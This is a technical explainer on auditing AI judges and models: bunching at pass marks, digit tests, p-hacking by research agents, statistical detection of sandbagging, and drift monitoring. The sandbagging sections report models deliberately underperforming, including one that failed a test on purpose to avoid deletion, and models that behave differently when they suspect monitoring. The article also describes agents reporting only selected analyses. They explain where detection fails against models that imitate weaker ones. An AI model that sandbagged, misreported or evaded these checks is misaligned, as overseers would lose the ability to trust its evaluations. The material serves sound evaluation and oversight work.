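An operator who reruns an AI judge only on work that narrowly failed will create the same kind of jump. Rerunning it on narrow passes too avoids this, and keeping the first scores lets an auditor check whether the jump existed before the rerun. The judge shouldn't see its earlier score during the rerun. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave judges random earlier scores, all below the pass mark, and concluded that such scores compromise the independence of the new judgment.

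### Digit tests and Benford's law

Fraud investigators also look for invented numbers by checking their digits. In many collections of real amounts, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that start with digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of the numbers should start with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. People who invent amounts tend to use the digits more evenly. The usual test counts how often each of the nine first digits appears, calculates (observed count − expected count)²/expected count for each, and adds up the results. If the data follow the law, the total exceeds 15.5 about 5% of the time. A set of 100 invented amounts that used all nine first digits equally would give a total of about 40.

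Benford's law works best for large collections of numbers that range from very small to very large and have no fixed limits. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) applies it to customs declarations, using the rule of thumb that a trader should deal in at least one kind of good for every five transactions. The law is no use for ordinary exam scores, because if most students score between 50 and 90, hardly any honest scores start with 1.

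Fraudsters who know Benford's law can invent numbers that fit it. Barabesi and colleagues tested the values declared by traders whom investigators already suspected. The values passed the first-digit test, but new tests that also use the later digits flagged them. The researchers treat this as a reason for further checks, not as proof of fraud.

Cerqueti and Ventura adapted Benford's law in 2026 to test for manipulation of discrete scores. Their method uses the law's percentages to group scores by distance from the cutoff, rather than to check digits. On each side of the cutoff, the nearest 30.1% of scores form the first of nine groups, the next 17.6% form the second, and so on. If the distribution is symmetrical around the cutoff, the boundaries between groups will be equally far from it on both sides. The method repeats this on narrower and narrower ranges of scores to focus on the area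 near the cutoff.

Asymmetry is weak evidence of manipulation, because unmanipulated scores are usually distributed asymmetrically around a pass mark unless the mark is at the distribution's peak. Cerqueti and Ventura tried the method on two public datasets that had passed McCrary's test, and found asymmetry in both. One contained the winning or losing margins of Islamic parties in Turkish local elections. The median party lost by about 31 percentage points, so we would expect more narrow defeats than narrow wins even without fraud. Cerqueti and Ventura's simulations don't include scores that someone has pushed past a cutoff, so they don't show how well the method detects that.

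Language models weaken digit tests further. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that the digits in a large collection of training text closely follow Benford's law. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often. The models produced too many small digits, and the first wrong digit in each of Mistral-7B's mistakes followed a pattern close to Benford's. Expense claims invented by a model may therefore fit Benford's law better than those invented by a person. These were small models, and current ones may behave differently, so an investigator would need to test the model in question.

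### Moving the pass mark

If the pass mark is 70, scores may pile up there only because the AI judge favours round numbers. A gap at 69 doesn't show that the pass mark caused the pile-up, because the judge may rarely give a 69 anyway.

A better test is to move the pass mark and see whether the spike follows. The operator has the judge score the same work with the mark at 70, with the mark at 73, and with no mark in the prompt, leaving everything else unchanged. Two imaginary judges might give these results on 1,000 essays:

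| Pass mark in the prompt | Judge A: scores of 70 | Judge A: scores of 73 | Judge B: scores of 70 | Judge B: scores of 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 140 | 5 | 140 | 5 |
| 73 | 140 | 5 | 60 | 85 |
| None | 140 | 5 | 60 | 5 |

With the pass mark at 70, the two judges look identical. Judge A gives too many 70s wherever the mark is set. Judge B does too, but it also raises about 80 essays to whatever the mark is. The operator can check this by moving the mark to 73 and looking at individual essays. Most of those that rise to 73 should have scored slightly lower when the prompt contained no mark. Scores also vary between identical calls, so the operator should run each version of the prompt a few times.

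A judge might also use the pass mark to interpret the scale. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four AI judges with strict and lenient versions of the same safety rules. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, and at least 99% of those changes were from unsafe to safe, as intended. A judge this sensitive to threshold wording might raise all its scores when the pass mark goes up. The operator should therefore also compare scores far from the mark, to distinguish this change of scale from bunching.

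Telling a judge what happens to those who fail can affect its verdicts separately from the pass mark. *Context Over Content* (2026) told three judges that their verdicts could lead to a model's retraining, shutdown or deployment. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the share of responses they called unsafe stayed the same or fell. An operator who moves the pass mark should therefore keep any description of the consequences the same.

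The simplest precaution is to leave the pass mark out of the prompt and let ordinary software decide who passes. The judge then can't aim for the mark unless it guesses what the mark is. The operator should also avoid setting the mark at a score the judge gives often, because a slight change in severity could then change many results at once.

Whoever produces the work can also cause bunching. If developers keep revising their systems until an honest judge passes them, the final scores will pile up just above the mark. Hiding the mark from the judge won't prevent this, but first-attempt scores would show whether the revisions caused the pile-up.

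There seems to be little direct evidence on whether AI judges bunch scores at a pass mark. The studies of favourite numbers found spikes but didn't vary the pass mark, and the two studies of wording and consequences measured changes in verdicts. An operator can't tell from this evidence whether AI judges behave like New York's teachers.

### AI research agents and p-values

Many scientific fields use a p-value of 0.05 as a pass mark. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which for common tests means that the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Trying several analyses and reporting one that passes is called p-hacking.

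A caliper test looks for bunching by comparing the number of results just above the pass mark with the number just below it. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) used it on estimates of how much the pandemic harmed learning and found little consistent evidence of p-hacking. But only three estimates fell within the standard distance of the pass mark, so the test at that width had little chance of detecting it.

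AI agents can try many analyses quickly. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and question but different prior beliefs, for example that immigration weakens or strengthens support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses and chose one to report, at a cost of about $1.68. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. Across four such questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports.

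This is clear evidence of selective analysis, but a caliper test could easily miss it. Someone who stops at the first significant result will often land just past 1.96, while an agent that picks the strongest of 100 results can land well beyond it. If the analyses were independent and there was no real effect, the agent's best result would typically be about 2.5 standard errors from zero. Analyses of the same data are related, which makes extreme results less likely, but the two groups of agents in the immigration study still differed by an average of 5.7 on this measure, compared with 0.6 for human researchers with opposing views.

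Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with those of many other reasonable analyses of the same data. Their m-value is the probability that such an analysis would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. When they applied it to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses were among the most extreme 5%, which suggests some selection.

Other evidence on AI agents is mixed. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that automated research systems favoured experiments with strong test results when deciding what to report. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents started with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Neither finding shows whether p-values pile up at 0.05.

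Large collections of AI-written papers could help answer that. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes 651 economics papers that AI agents wrote without human guidance. But clusters of similar p-values in such a set would need careful interpretation, because they could come from the same habitual choice of method. *AI “Errors”* (2026) repeated a study that had involved 164 human teams and found that AI models used a much narrower range of methods than the teams, so their results varied less.

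*The More You Automate, the Less You See* recommends that journals require the complete logs and code of automated research. With these, an auditor can count how many analyses an AI agent tried and see where the reported one ranks among them, and so may not need to infer selection from the published p-values.

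## Detecting deliberate underperformance from answer patterns

Clinical psychologists sometimes have to decide whether a patient who does badly on a memory test is really impaired or is pretending, for example to win compensation. One method is to show the patient a series of pictures, then repeatedly present two pictures and ask which one was in the series. A patient who remembers nothing will still guess right about half the time. A patient who gets far fewer than half right probably recognised many of the pictures and deliberately chose the wrong ones.

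Auditors of AI systems have the same problem with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. New York's teachers raised other people's scores, but a model may lower its own because showing a dangerous ability could lead to restrictions or retraining. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a model that worked out all the right answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to protect itself.

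### Scores below chance

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. If it guesses at random, it should get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 4.3. A score of 12 is three standard deviations below that, and guessing would produce a score of 12 or less only about once in a thousand tests. Guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation, and answering some questions correctly on purpose would raise the expected score above 25. The model probably identified many of the right answers and avoided them. If it avoided every right answer it could identify and guessed the rest, it identified about 52, since guessing on the other 48 would give about 12 right.

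The test can't detect deliberate underperformance at a score of 25. A model that can't answer any of the 100 questions will score about 25 by guessing, but so will a model that can answer all of them and picks its responses at random. A model that can answer 90 but answers only 60 correctly is even less likely to be detected, because its score is far above chance.

The test can also miss a model that avoids every correct answer it knows, if it knows few of them. With a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the test flags scores of 17 or less. A model that knew 20 answers, avoided them all and guessed on the rest would average 20, so the test would catch it only about a quarter of the time.

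Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect when questions have more options, because random guessing gives a lower expected score and leaves less room to fall below it. On 100 questions with two options each, the test has an even chance of catching a model that knows 17 answers and deliberately avoids them. For the same chance of detection, the model would have to know and avoid about 30 answers with four options, and about 54 with ten.

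A very low score can also have an innocent explanation. If an error shifts the answer key by one position, an honest and knowledgeable model will score close to zero. Questions based on popular misconceptions can push honest scores below chance, because a model that shares the misconception will choose the tempting wrong answer more often than a guesser. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) adds that the way a program selects a model's output can also produce low scores, so a below-chance result is compatible with deliberate avoidance but doesn't prove it.

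Cacioli notes that below-chance scores are rare even among people who deliberately underperform. Clinicians therefore combine several tests and use cutoff scores instead of relying on this one sign.

### Small models told to underperform

Cacioli tried the below-chance test on three small models from 2024: Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, once normally and once after an instruction to underperform. Guessing would score 10%. No model scored significantly below that in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law.

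Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to "deliberately underperform". They gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. They could avoid right answers, because when Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's score on economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%.

Llama followed the instruction. Its psychology score, for example, fell from 57.6% to 41.8%. But that is still far above chance, and an auditor who saw only that score would have no reason to suspect anything.

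When Llama underperformed, it chose some answer positions more often than others, as described in the first section. Entropy, used earlier to measure how much a grade reveals, can also measure this imbalance. Dividing the entropy of the answer positions by its maximum, log₂ 10 for ten options, gives 1 if a model uses all ten positions equally and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

Cacioli's second study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave the three models the same 2,000 questions again. Llama's entropy fell from 0.972 when it answered honestly to 0.681 when it underperformed, which is equivalent to going from 9.4 equally used positions to 4.8. Option E received 51.2% of the answers, and F and G together received 29.3%.

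This difference is much too large to be due to chance, even in a short test. Over 100 answers, a model that used all ten positions at random would have an average measured entropy of about 0.98, and a value below 0.95 would be rare.

### Rotating the options

The concentration of answers on E could have come from the questions. If the question writers had often put the most tempting wrong answer in the middle of the list, a model that chose tempting wrong answers would have favoured the middle too.

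To check this, the second study rotated the ten options in each question by one to nine places, with those at the end returning to the start. If Llama had been choosing answers for their content, its choices should have moved with them. But the share of E answers barely changed, from 51.2% to 49.9%, and the shares for F and G each changed by less than a point. Turning the original distribution into the rotated one would require moving only 2.5% of the answers, compared with 48.1% to turn the honest distribution into the underperforming one.

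Llama's accuracy after the rotation also depended heavily on the position of the right answer. It got 72.1% of questions right when the answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. The 72.1% is nearly twice the model's honest score of 38.0%, so the instruction to do badly improved its results on those questions.

The study's main planned test gave a less clear result. Before collecting the data, Cacioli had decided to conclude that the model followed position only if, among other conditions, it chose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half the questions. It did so on 37.3%. Its choice followed the content on 19.7% and neither the letter nor the content on the remaining 43.0%, so the result was ambiguous under the planned criteria. The result was still unclear when the test was repeated with some randomness in the model's output, because the share of questions on which the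 choice followed neither grew to 64.6%.

The 50% threshold was probably too demanding. If Llama had ignored the questions and drawn each letter at random from its two distributions, the letters would have matched only about 31% of the time. The content still had some influence, since Llama chose E about half the time overall but 72.1% of the time when E was right. The overall distribution is therefore good evidence that Llama shifted towards the middle positions, but it doesn't show how the model chose any particular answer.

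These results come from one model that followed one very explicit instruction. Qwen and Phi showed no fall in entropy, but they also hardly underperformed. Nobody has measured how often the check would flag a model that wasn't deliberately underperforming, and other unusual or stressful prompts might also make a model concentrate its answers on a few positions. Some models favour certain positions even under normal conditions. In the first study, Phi chose the last option, J, for 18.8% of its normal answers. An auditor should therefore compare a model's answer positions with its own earlier record, and preferably rotate the options too.

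A more capable model could choose wrong answers because their content is plausible, which would leave the distribution of answer positions unchanged. This check might even become less useful as models get better at sandbagging.

### Item response theory

The next place to look is at which questions the model gets wrong. A test-taker that fails easy questions and passes hard ones is suspicious even if its total is ordinary. Psychometricians study such patterns with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In the common two-parameter version, the probability of a right answer is

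P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the test-taker's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty, which is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of getting it right.
- a is the question's discrimination, which determines how quickly the chance of a right answer rises with ability.

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits, the unit that the many-facet Rasch model uses for the severity of graders. If a question has a discrimination of 1, a model whose ability is 2.2 logits above the question's difficulty will get it right 90% of the time, and one 2.2 logits below will get it right 10% of the time. With a discrimination of 2, the chances are about 99% and 1%, so the question separates the two models better.

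As with the Rasch model, software estimates the parameters from many test-takers' answers. The auditor can then keep the question parameters fixed and estimate a new model's ability from its answers. Unlike raw percentages, the ability estimates for two models are on the same scale even if the models answered different questions.

The formula lets the chance of success fall to zero on very hard questions. On multiple-choice tests, where guessing still gets some answers right, a third parameter can set a minimum chance, such as 25% for four options.

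Tests for people often have thousands of takers, but an AI test may have only a couple of hundred, so estimates of the question parameters are less certain. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, split their models into two random halves and estimated the parameters of one safety test separately in each. The 25 questions that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding mild assumptions about which parameter values are plausible raised this to 68%. Without a safeguard like this, an auditor could mistake errors in the question parameters for strange behaviour by a model.

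### Person-fit

A person-fit statistic measures how probable a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. A widely used one, l_z, starts with the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern:

l = Σ [x·ln P + (1 − x)·ln(1 − P)]

Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P comes from the two-parameter formula. The statistic then compares l with what we would expect from a test-taker of that ability:

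l_z = (l − E) / S

E and S are the mean and standard deviation of l for such a test-taker, calculated from the same probabilities: E = Σ [P·ln P + (1 − P)·ln(1 − P)], and S² = Σ P(1 − P)·[ln(P / (1 − P))]². A strongly negative l_z means the pattern is unusually improbable.

Suppose two models each get ten questions right on a test with ten easy and ten hard questions, all with the same discrimination. Their estimated ability is therefore the same, and it gives each model a 90% chance of getting an easy question right and a 10% chance of getting a hard one right. The first model gets nine easy questions and one hard one right. Its log-likelihood l is −6.5, which equals the expected value, so its l_z is 0. The second gets six easy questions and four hard ones right. Its l is −19.7 and the standard deviation S is 2.9, so its l_z is −4.5. At this ability, the second pattern is about 530,000 times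 less probable than the first.

Suppose a model would honestly get 45 of 50 easy questions and 5 of 50 hard ones right, but deliberately misses ten of the easy ones. It now gets 35 easy and 5 hard questions right, for a total of 40. This also lowers its estimated ability, which partly hides the sandbagging. But a genuinely weaker model with the same total would typically get 38 easy and 2 hard questions right. The sandbagging model gets too many hard questions right for its apparent ability, and its l_z is about −2.4.

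An honest model can also have a low l_z. It may have seen some of the hard questions during training, or it may lose marks on easy ones because the scoring program can't parse its answers. A specialist model could do well on advanced chemistry questions but poorly on history questions. Person-fit analysis only makes sense when the questions measure a single ability, or when the auditor applies it to each ability separately.

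AI safety tests don't all measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied item response theory to eight of them, with 5,255 questions and up to 192 models. One common factor explained 47% of the differences in ability between models, and three factors explained 77%. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, so models that did well on one test often did badly on another. A person-fit check across all eight tests could flag an honest model just for having this mix of high and low scores.

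### How well person-fit detects prompted sandbagging

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then used person-fit statistics on a single test of 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, where a refusal counts as a right answer. They got models to sandbag by telling them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This raised the models' scores, because they were hiding how readily they would normally comply with harmful requests. Sandbagging on a test of ability lowers scores instead. The same statistics apply to both, but the detection rates may not carry over to models that hide a skill.

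In some runs the instruction applied to every request, which the researchers call uniform sandbagging. In others it applied only to the kind of harmful request that the model usually handled worst, or only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers set the cutoff for l_z so that it flagged 10% of 171 models running normally, so a flag is a reason to look again but not enough to accuse a model of sandbagging.

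| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit | Typical change in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Only on its weakest kind of request | 28 of 31 (90%) | 0.24 to 0.35 logits |
| Only when a phrase appeared | 29 of 30 (97%) | 0.24 to 0.35 logits |
| On every request | 11 of 31 (35%) | 1.69 logits |

Person-fit statistics work well when caution is selective because the answers then reflect two levels of caution. The model refuses some requests that only a very strict model would refuse, but complies with others that even a fairly lenient model would refuse. When the model is cautious throughout, its answers look much like those of a stricter ordinary model, and the estimated ability rises to match.

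The rate at which person-fit flagged uniform runs, 35% overall, also varied with the prompt. It flagged 7 of 10 when the prompt gave the model an incentive to be cautious, but only 4 of 21 with the other two wordings. If all 31 runs were independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate would be about 21% to 53%. The runs probably reused the same ten or eleven models with different wordings, so the real uncertainty is greater.

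An auditor needs data from ordinary models to set the cutoff. In theory, l_z follows a standard normal distribution, so the lowest 10% of ordinary models should be below −1.28. Among the 171 models, the lowest 10% were below −0.87. An auditor who used −1.28 instead of −0.87 would have flagged fewer than 10% of the ordinary models and probably missed more of the sandbagging ones.

### Comparing ability with an earlier estimate

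Uniform sandbagging is easier to detect if the auditor has an earlier estimate of the model's ability. The ability-shift test estimates the model's ability again from a short set of questions. It flags the model if the two estimates differ by more than chance would normally produce on such a short test.

A question adds a²·P(1 − P) to the precision of the ability estimate, where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering it correctly. For a question with a discrimination of 1, this is greatest when P is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Forty such questions give a total precision of 10 and a standard error of 1/√10, or about 0.32 logits. The typical shift of 1.69 logits under uniform sandbagging is more than five times that. The shifts of 0.24 to 0.35 logits under selective sandbagging are about one standard error, so 40 questions would usually be too few to detect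 them.

Each test therefore catches runs that the other misses. In the HarmBench experiment, a 40-question ability test flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including all 17 that person-fit missed with the two less effective wordings. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of the runs for each kind of sandbagging.

Using two tests also raises the chance of a false alarm, as testing several calibration bins does. If the ability test flagged 5% of honest models, independently of the 10% that the person-fit test flags, at least one test would flag 14.5% of honest models.

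The ability test also needs an earlier estimate, made while the model was behaving normally. If the model was already sandbagging then, there may be no shift to find. A real shift can also have other causes, such as an update to the model or a provider quietly replacing it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues check for such changes by comparing individual answers with saved ones. For a new model, an auditor could use an estimate from an earlier stage of training, but this would be less reliable because the model's ability has probably changed since.

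The models in this experiment sandbagged only because a prompt instructed them to. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to sandbag, or that vary their answers more cleverly, might be harder to catch. The rates of 94% to 97% therefore apply to unsophisticated sandbagging, and we shouldn't expect them for a model that is trying to avoid detection by these tests.

### The order of the scores

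Scores may also form a suspicious pattern over time. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) simulates an agent that performs 50 tasks, each scored from 0 to 90 for how dangerous the agent's response is. If the total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut the agent down. Otherwise they release it to act without supervision. The agent prefers dangerous actions but knows the rules, so it has a reason to hold back during the test.

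Dyer and colleagues calculated the agent's best strategy. When the limit is generous, the agent acts dangerously for several tasks and then becomes much more careful. An agent that lacks dangerous abilities gets low scores from the start. The researchers decided between these two explanations using the ratio of the sequence of scores' probability under each.

With a limit of 500, this test separated the two almost perfectly. A single response scored at 90 would nearly use up a limit of 100, and with that limit the test became almost useless if the agent expected even 100 unsupervised steps after its release. The agent then had to be careful from the start, so its scores looked like those of an incapable agent.

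The simulation gives the auditor an advantage that real auditors don't have, because the test uses the agent's exact strategy. A real model might sandbag in some other way. But the result suggests that auditors should keep the model from knowing how strict the limit is, as Dyer and colleagues recommend.

### An auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the best test so far of whether people can detect trained sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were honest, and another team tried to find out which were sandbagging. The first team could prove which models were sandbagging because a secret password made each of them score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test.

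The auditing team had three or four people and didn't know how many of the models were sandbagging. They saw the results of five sets of tasks, including science questions, programming, computer security challenges and games of tic-tac-toe. They could also compare each model with a weaker one they knew was honest. To win, they had to identify both sandbagging models, clear all three honest ones, and give understandable evidence for each accusation.

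In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and were confident that one of the two sandbagging models was the only one fit for release.

In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models on a few worked examples. A sharp improvement after training on one correct example would suggest that the model already had the ability. The training helped them catch the sandbagging model they had missed and clear one of the honest ones. But they also dropped their correct suspicion of the other sandbagging model, so they finished with two right out of five.

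Someone guessing by coin toss five times would get at most one right about 19% of the time, and at most two right half the time. The results therefore don't show that the auditors did worse than chance, but they give no sign that the auditors did better. Later analysis suggests that more time would have helped. The auditors hadn't tried training on every model and task, and training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it also raised some honest models' scores, so improvement after training doesn't prove sandbagging.

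Taylor and colleagues had earlier run a trial game with five simpler models. Reading answers and changing prompts mostly worked there, although the auditors missed one of the two sandbagging models. The study used only ten models and one auditing team across both games, so it can't provide a general detection rate. Also, people trying to fool the auditors had deliberately trained the sandbagging models. A model that began sandbagging by accident, or reasoned openly about doing so, might be easier to catch.

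A model that imitates a weaker one well leaves no distinctive answer pattern. It scores above chance, gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, and can spread its answers over the options as the weaker model does. In the earlier example, a model that got 38 easy questions and 2 hard ones right would have an l_z close to zero, whether it was doing its best or deliberately imitating a model at that level.

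An auditor can't tell the two cases apart using those answers alone and needs other evidence, such as an earlier score or better results on similar work outside the test. The auditors in the game had no earlier scores, and the rules prevented them from trying to identify the original models, so they couldn't have used the ability-shift test. A developer auditing its own model would usually have both the earlier scores and the original model.

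### Models that suspect a test

A model that can recognise a test can behave differently in it without being told to. According to IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's tests but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, AISI also found that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether someone was monitoring them.

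A model that suspects it is being tested may well behave as usual rather than sandbag. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that such awareness was linked to a concrete choice by a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in 43% of its audit transcripts, but objects that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, an auditor can't tell whether the awareness made the model's test results better than its ordinary performance, worse or no different.

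## Monitoring drift: has the system changed or the judge?

Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot and has an AI judge pass or fail 1,000 of its answers each week. The judge has passed about 78% for months, but this week it passed only 72%. The chatbot may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter, perhaps because its provider updated the model. If the company blames the wrong one, it will either undo harmless changes to the chatbot or keep giving customers worse answers.

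### Control charts and distances between distributions

The company first needs to know whether the fall is larger than the usual variation. A control chart, which Walter Shewhart invented at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing, plots each week's result with limits three standard errors above and below the long-run average. With 1,000 answers and an average of 78%, the standard error is 1.3 points, so the limits are about 74% and 82%, and 72% is outside them. If the underlying pass rate were stable, a weekly result would fall outside the limits by chance about once in 370 weeks. If the answers come in related groups, the formula understates the normal variation, so it is safer to base the limits on how much past weeks varied.

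A control chart tests each week separately, so it is slow to detect small changes. If the pass rate fell permanently by 1.3 points, the chart would take about 44 weeks on average to raise an alarm. A CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small shortfalls from week to week. Each week it adds the distance below the average, minus an allowance of half a standard error (0.65 points here), and resets the total to zero if it would go negative. After weeks of 76% and 77%, the total is 1.35 + 0.35 = 1.7 points. A week of 79% then brings it down to 0.05. With a second total for increases and an alarm at five standard errors, the chart would detect the permanent fall in about 10 weeks on average and raise a false alarm about once in nine years.

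Both charts follow only the average, so they can miss a change in how the scores spread over the scale. To detect that, an auditor can measure the distance between the old and new score distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest difference, at any score, between the shares of work at or below that score. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

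JS = ½ Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/m)

Here p and q are the old and new shares of work at each score, and m is their average. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no scores in common.

Suppose a judge has been using every whole number from 0 to 99 equally often. The table shows two ways it might change. It also shows the distance between two samples of 1,000 scores that an unchanged judge would exceed 5% of the time.

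| Change | Average score | KS | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only multiples of five | −2 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Gives each score below 50 a fifth less often and each other score a fifth more often | +5 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| None (exceeded by chance 5% of the time) | – | about 0.06 | about 0.05 |

JS divergence easily detects the judge's new preference for round numbers, which KS would probably miss because scores move only to nearby values. KS detects the general upward shift, which JS would probably miss because the share of work given each score hardly changes. Auditors should use both measures if possible.

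Neither distance shows whether the work or the judge changed, because the old and new scores are for different work.

### Why testing all the time causes false alarms

A company that updates its dashboard after every answer may also test for a change after every answer. Each further test is another chance of a false alarm, as with separate tests of calibration bins. If nothing has changed and an analyst tests all the data collected so far at the usual 5% level after each new batch, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 tests and 37% after 100. An analyst who never stops testing will eventually get one.

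Li (2026) tested a method that *Who Drifted* describes as standard industry practice. It compares a judge's recent scores on human-labelled items with its earlier ones, and repeats the test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing changed. In runs where the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change, so a team using this test might mistake false alarms for quick detection.

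### Betting against "nothing has changed"

An e-process lets an auditor check for a change after every new score while limiting the overall chance of a false alarm. It works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit and repeatedly bets that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large gain is evidence of a change.

Suppose a judge originally passed 80% of a fixed set of essays. The auditor now has it rescore randomly chosen essays from the set, one at a time, and bets that it has become stricter. One possible bet multiplies the auditor's money by 1.4 when the judge fails an essay and by 0.9 when it passes one. If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the judge fails the first two essays, passes the third and fails the fourth, the money goes from 1 to 1.40,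 1.96, 1.76 and 2.47.

The auditor raises an alarm if the money ever reaches 20 units. If nothing has changed, the probability of this is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues, by an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. To keep the false-positive rate to at most α, the auditor sets the threshold at 1/α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates the rule with a threshold of 2, noting that a gambler making fair bets has at most an even chance of ever doubling the starting money. Ville's inequality holds because fair bets can't increase the average amount of money per gambler. If more than 1 in 20 gamblers reached 20 units and stopped there, the average would be more than the 1 unit each started with.

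If the judge now passes only 60% of the essays, the money typically grows by about 7% with each rescoring and reaches 20 after about 42 rescorings. A single test planned in advance would need about 29 rescorings for an 80% chance of detecting this change. The e-process is slower because it allows the auditor to check the results at any time. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) objects that e-processes often lose a lot of power when the maximum sample size is fixed. Part of the loss comes from using a threshold that stays valid however long the test runs. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), an auditor who commits to a final date can use a lower threshold, but loses the guarantee if the test continues past that date.

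A fixed bet also loses money slowly while the judge is unchanged. After 200 rescorings by an unchanged judge, the gambler in the example would typically have only 0.03 units left and would then need about 90 rescorings to detect the stricter judge, instead of 42. It is better to adjust the bet as evidence arrives, betting very little when recent scores look normal. The bets remain fair as long as the auditor sets each one before seeing the next score.

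### Telling the causes apart with anchors

Li uses one set of bets to watch the product and another to watch the judge. In the experiments, the product's output was a stream of chatbot answers from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings on five criteria. A cheap model scored every answer, and a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored a random 30% of them. To monitor the product, Li combined the two models' scores by prediction-powered inference and bet that quality had fallen.

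The second set of bets uses 200 anchor items with fixed human ratings. After every five new answers, the current judge rescores one anchor chosen at random. The monitor calculates the gap between the judge's score and the human rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

g = (judge's score − human rating + 1) / 2

With scores between 0 and 1, the bet that the judge has become harsher multiplies the money by 1 + λ(g₀ − g), where g₀ is the original judge's average gap over all the anchors and λ is the size of the bet. A second bet, with the sign reversed, gains when the judge becomes more lenient, so the five criteria need ten bets. An alarm sounds when any bet reaches 100 units. If the judge hasn't changed, each bet has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 units, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

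If the chatbot gets worse, the anchors and their human ratings stay the same. Only a change in the judge, including its instructions or the software running it, can move the average gap. Li's rule uses this to choose among three verdicts:

- None: neither monitor raises an alarm.
- Judge: the anchors raise an alarm before the product monitor does, or within a set number of answers afterwards. Li calls this waiting period the guard window.
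- System: the product monitor raises an alarm, and the anchors raise none before the guard window ends.

Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers in which something changed after the first 300, then repeated the experiments on summaries from a second public dataset. These are the results with a guard window of 300 items, or with the standard settings where the window made no difference:

| Test | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
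|---|---|---|
| New judge version detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Worse product attributed to the product | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| False alarms from the anchors when nothing changed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| False alarms from the usual rolling test when nothing changed | 75% | 67% |

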